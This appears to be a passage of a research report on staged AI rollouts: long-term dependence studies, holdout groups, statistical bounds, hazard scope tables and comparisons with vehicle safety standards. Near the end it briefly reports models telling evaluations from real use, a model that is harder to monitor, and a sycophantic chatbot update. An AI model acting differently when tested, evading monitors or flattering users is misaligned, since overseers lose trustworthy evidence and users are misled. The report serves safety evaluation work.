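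Attachment grew over the same period. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week, and faster with the eager versions. Most of this rise came in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so the end of the trial may partly explain it. People who discussed emotional subjects relied on the model more than those who discussed politics. The gap was 7.2 points in the first week and 10.1 in the fourth, so a one-week stage would have understated it by more than a quarter. A developer who tracked only how much people enjoyed the conversations would have missed the growing attachment.

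Not every study finds growing dependence. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier five-week study in which 89 people chatted socially with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day. They became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

Taking a system away can reveal effects that built up before a study began. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person. Some participants said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI.

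The reduction in loneliness was greater among people with older accounts, but it didn't depend on how much time they spent with AI each day. If years of use cause the effect, a rollout stage with only new users won't show it, however heavily they use the system. But people who joined ChatGPT early may differ from later users in other ways. Participants also knew which group they were in, and the study included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

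Some slow harms may show early signs. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a 2026 set of experiments, people solved problems with AI help for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had help. A developer could run a similar test every month during a stage to see whether the effect grows. Time spent with the product is a less reliable sign. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of dependence didn't match some existing measures, especially time-based ones.

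### Holding back a random group

The most direct way to look for slow harms after launch is to keep a random group of people on the old version, or without the system, for several months. If the gap in outcomes between this group and everyone else widens each month, longer use is a likely cause.

Online platforms have long used such holdouts. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, who largely agreed that long-term effects rarely go in the opposite direction from short-term ones. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

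The exceptions often involve content quality. Facebook weakened its measures against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, this group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. Use of a sycophantic chatbot could plausibly follow the same pattern. These results concern business measures such as activity, so the 95 percent figure is weak evidence about harms such as dependence.

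Facebook has also kept ads from a random 0.5 percent of its users since 2013, according to Stanford HAI. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied 53,083 users with and without ads and found no significant difference between the two groups in how much they valued Facebook. A company can therefore maintain a holdout for many years, and a large holdout can provide useful evidence that an effect is small.

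The held-back group has to be large to detect rare harms. Suppose severe dependence affects 0.10 percent of people without the new system and 0.15 percent of those with it. With the same false-alarm rate and power as in the canary calculation, the developer must hold back about 31,000 people, even if it can compare them with a much larger group of users. If 60 percent of the people held back switch to a rival chatbot with the same effect, the difference shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 percentage points, and the developer must hold back about 255,000 people.

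Withholding the system from individuals reveals little about interference, because they still live among people who have it. A job seeker without an AI writing tool still applies to employers who have stopped trusting cover letters. To measure that effect, the developer would have to withhold the system from whole clusters of people.

People held back on the old version lose whatever benefits the new system brings, and the developer has to keep the old version running and secure. The new version will also change during the comparison, so after six months and five updates, the developer will be measuring the effect of the launched version and its updates together. *SQR* (2018), a guide to expanding online experiments, warns that most long-term holdouts end without teaching anything. It recommends them only when the developer has a clear question, such as whether people will use a feature differently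 over time.

A holdout also doesn't protect the people who already have the system. To protect most users, the developer can give the first group a head start. If a harm takes eight months to appear and the first group gets access six months before the public, the developer will see the harm when most users have had the system for only two months. With a ten-month head start, it would see the harm before general release.

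## How should a stage report what it cannot show?

Even a developer that gives a system to whole towns, or keeps a holdout for months, will leave some hazards unstudied. The scope statement lists these alongside the hazards the stage tested. It is mainly for the people deciding whether to widen access, but it also helps anyone who later judges that decision.

### Putting the scope in the claim

In a safety case, each claim should state the population, uses, period and product version that its evidence covers. Suppose a developer tries an assistant on 20,000 people and finds no case of it showing one user's data to another. No trial could prove that this never happens, but the developer could claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the fault affects at most 0.015 percent of invited English-speaking adults who use version 3.1 for text conversations over four weeks.

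If these limits appear only in an appendix, people who repeat the result will probably leave them out. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* tells business readers that Astra produced about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol "across more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks". The word "internal" is the only sign in that sentence that the tasks came from OpenAI's staff.

The safety case should also list every known gap as an unresolved reason for doubt. Safety engineers call such doubts assurance deficits. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) gives three sources of them, and all three could occur in this trial:

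- Weak evidence: the trial supports a limit of 0.015 percent, but the developer needs 0.001 percent.
- A claim that engineers have only partly broken down into smaller ones: children will use the assistant, but the safety case has no claim about them.
- An assumption that stops holding: the developer changes the model after the trial.

### One row for each hazard

The statement can take the form of a table with one row per hazard, answering four questions:

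1. How many people faced the hazard?
2. Would the monitoring have detected a failure?
3. What is the smallest rate that the stage could have found?
4. What other evidence does the developer need?

The first two answers determine the third. If n people faced the hazard and the monitoring catches a share d of failures, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound after a clean record of about

3 / (n × d)

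With 20,000 people and perfect detection, the bound is 0.015 percent. If the monitoring catches only half of the failures, the bound rises to 0.03 percent. The stage supports no bound on a fault that nobody faced (n = 0) or on one that everyone faced but nobody could have noticed (d = 0).

Each row gives the hazard one of four verdicts. A hazard is "measured" if enough failures occurred to estimate their rate. It is "detectable only above a stated rate" if the stage can establish only an upper bound on the failure rate. It is "testable only by deliberate attack" if the failure depends on someone trying to cause it. It is "outside the stage's reach" if nobody encountered the hazard or nobody would have noticed it.

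In the hypothetical stage below, 20,000 invited English-speaking adults had 400,000 conversations over four weeks. Reviewers read a random sample of 4,000 conversations and found made-up references in 120. Nobody recorded any of the other failures.

| Hazard | People who faced it | Detection | Smallest rate the stage could have found | Other evidence needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up references | All 20,000 | Reviewers checked every reference in 4,000 conversations | 0.075% of conversations | None for this group | Measured: 3% of conversations (range 2.5 to 3.6%) |
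| One user's data shown to another | All 20,000 | Software checks every reply and misses nothing | 0.015% of users | Inspection of how the product stores data | Detectable only above 0.015% |
| Dangerous medical advice | 6,000 who asked about health | Automated grader catches 80% | 0.06% of those users | Enriched sample of health questions | Detectable only above 0.06% |
| Help with making a weapon | No known attackers | Filters record attempts | None | Red-teaming by specialists | Testable only by deliberate attack |
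| Legal advice that causes losses months later | 1,500 who asked about the law | None | None | Lawyers' review of saved answers | Outside the stage's reach |
| Harm to children | Nobody | None | None | Supervised trial with parents' permission | Outside the stage's reach |
| Failures in other languages | Nobody | Grader reads only English | None | Trial in each language | Outside the stage's reach |
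| Dependence after a year's use | Nobody | One survey, in week four | None | Long head start for the first users | Outside the stage's reach |
| Harms of mass adoption | Nobody | None | None | Release to whole towns or firms | Outside the stage's reach |

The 0.015 percent limit applies to the first four weeks of use by people like the participants, including in their willingness to accept an invitation. Among 50 million such people, it would still allow 7,500 cases in those four weeks. Multiplying it by 13, the number of four-week periods in a year, gives a valid yearly limit of about 0.2 percent only if the risk stays constant from month to month, which a four-week stage can't show.

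The chance that at least one bound is wrong also grows with the number of bounds, for the same reason that a canary with many measures raises more false alarms. To be 95 percent confident in ten bounds at once, the developer should replace the 3 in the formula with 5.3, which raises the bound for all 20,000 users from 0.015 to about 0.026 percent.

Some hazards need more than one row. If the survey in week four measures dependence, the result belongs in a row for four weeks of use, and the row for a year of use should remain empty.

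### How automated driving handles the same problem

Makers of automated vehicles declare an operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself, such as motorways in dry weather. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. According to UL, which publishes the standard, the case must include a credible argument that the vehicle will detect and classify relevant objects within its intended domain.

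Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, asks who or what handles the situation when a system leaves its specified environment. A car can often sense heavy rain and slow down or stop, but a chatbot can't reliably tell that its user is fourteen. Its developer therefore has to answer Koopman's question separately for each limit in the scope statement.

The international standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is closer still to the problem of a clean stage. It covers vehicles that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken, for example because the software misreads a scene. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them.

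Vehicle engineers evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly. For unknown ones, they need statistical tests to show that the risk is low enough, according to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). They can drive a representative distance and count the scenarios they hadn't anticipated. After release, they monitor vehicles on the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that this can include checking whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate. An AI developer could do the same by publishing an upper limit for unforeseen failures and later comparing it with what happened.

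The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a fake hand that fools the sensor checking whether the driver is holding the wheel. Representative driving is poor evidence about people who are trying to fool the car, so a scope statement needs a separate verdict for attacks. UL 4600, by contrast, covers physical attacks and foreseeable abuse.

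*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and presents UL 4600 as one of the standards that complement it. UL describes the requirements in UL 4600 as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and expects design teams to add to its checklists. UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that connect the safety case to what happens while the vehicle is in use.

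### The European code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes close to requiring a scope statement. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to the introduction to the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the start of enforcement to August 2026.

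A company that signs the code commits to giving the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Among other things, the report has to include:

- how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it, with the uncertainties and assumptions behind this;
- the versions on offer and how their risks differ;
- why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin;
- foreseeable conditions under which this justification "would no longer hold".

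The safety margin has to account for the limits of the company's assessments, and the code gives the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one example. Few developers have published such a record. OpenAI's replay forecasts provide one, and their errors would make a margin of 10 percent hard to defend.

The company also has to update the report when something materially undermines its justification, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy. Examples include access to more tools and a material change in how people use the model. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

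These reporting rules don't require a company to state how many people faced each hazard or the smallest failure rate it could have detected. The glossary mentions statistical power and a description of how tests differ from the real world, but only as examples of good evidence. The code also lists staged access as a way to reduce risk. A company could therefore use a stage to limit harm without reporting what the stage could show.

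The public may see little of the report, because companies have to publish a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information.

### What companies disclose

Companies' own safety frameworks are often vague about the limits of their evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on practice in high-risk industries. The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 34 percent. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54 percent.

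Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and all scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Without such a definition, a reader who learns that a stage could detect dangerous medical advice only at rates above 0.06 percent can't tell whether that is good enough. The scores reflect what companies had written down, not what they did, and some of the documents have since changed. OpenAI (2026) has published an additional framework on meeting legal requirements, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its safety rules.

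System cards, the technical reports that accompany new models, contain more specific warnings. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal activity appears "largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", although this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges limitations "introduced by evaluation awareness". Such warnings indicate that test results may not transfer, but not how large the error could be. OpenAI's check on Astra, which left out every replayed task where a model had mentioned a test, is more informative because it shows how much the result depends on test awareness that the model writes down.

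Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations don't methodically list the ways people could misuse their systems. They recommend that a company's risk register also record its scope and assumptions, the methods used to identify the risks, and changes between versions. A developer that keeps such a register already has much of the material for a scope statement.

### Keeping the statement from becoming boilerplate

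The caveat "results may not generalise to all users and contexts" would be true of any product, so it would never affect a decision. The law may encourage developers to be this vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework, which makes a precise commitment riskier than a vague one.

The best reply to this objection is to tie each gap to a restriction, a further test or a monitor. For the invented stage, the developer could write:

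| Gap | Action | Condition for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Restriction: an age check keeps them out | A supervised trial meets a limit set beforehand |
| Other languages | Test: 3,000 speakers of each language | No serious failure, which supports a limit of 0.1% if detection is perfect |
| Delayed harm from legal advice | Test: lawyers grade 500 saved answers | Dangerous errors stay below an agreed rate |
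| Use beyond four weeks | Monitor: monthly surveys of the first users | Dependence doesn't rise faster than in a control group |

A statement like this has consequences. If nobody runs the Spanish trial, the developer doesn't offer the assistant in Spanish.

In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel biological or chemical weapons. Given this uncertainty, it kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5, which should reduce the damage if the judgment is wrong.

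OpenAI relies partly on a monitor that checks all outside use of Astra involving tools for signs of misaligned behaviour. But the OpenAI card reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor can miss failures too, so the developer should estimate its detection rate before relying on it to catch failures that a stage cannot show.

Some gaps will have no practical remedy, and for those the statement should name the person who accepted the risk and give the reason. Attaching work to every gap also gives the product team a reason to list fewer gaps, so somebody outside the team should write the first draft, perhaps by going through the six differences between a stage and full release.

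### Hazards nobody has imagined

A table can't include a row for a hazard that nobody has thought of. But the developer can still publish who took part in the stage, what they did, for how long, and what the monitoring looked for. Anyone who later thinks of a new hazard can then work out whether the stage would have revealed it. For example, if a charity asks whether the assistant gives confusing instructions to blind people who use screen readers, the developer can check how many participants used one, instead of pointing to 20,000 users without a recorded problem.

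Such a description could have helped with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. A reader who knew what the A/B test measured could have noticed, without foreseeing sycophancy, that the test was unlikely to reveal a harm that users enjoy.

The developer can also quantify part of what remains unknown, as engineers do under ISO 21448. The reviewers in the invented stage read 4,000 random conversations. If they noted anything that looked wrong, they had a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. If they needed ten cases to recognise a new kind of failure, as OpenAI's researchers assumed for GPT-5.4, it would have to occur in about 1 in 250 conversations for them to have the same chance of recognising it.

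These limits apply only to failures that a careful reader would recognise in a conversation. A polite exchange may persuade somebody to stop seeing friends, and reading more conversations like it wouldn't necessarily reveal the harm.
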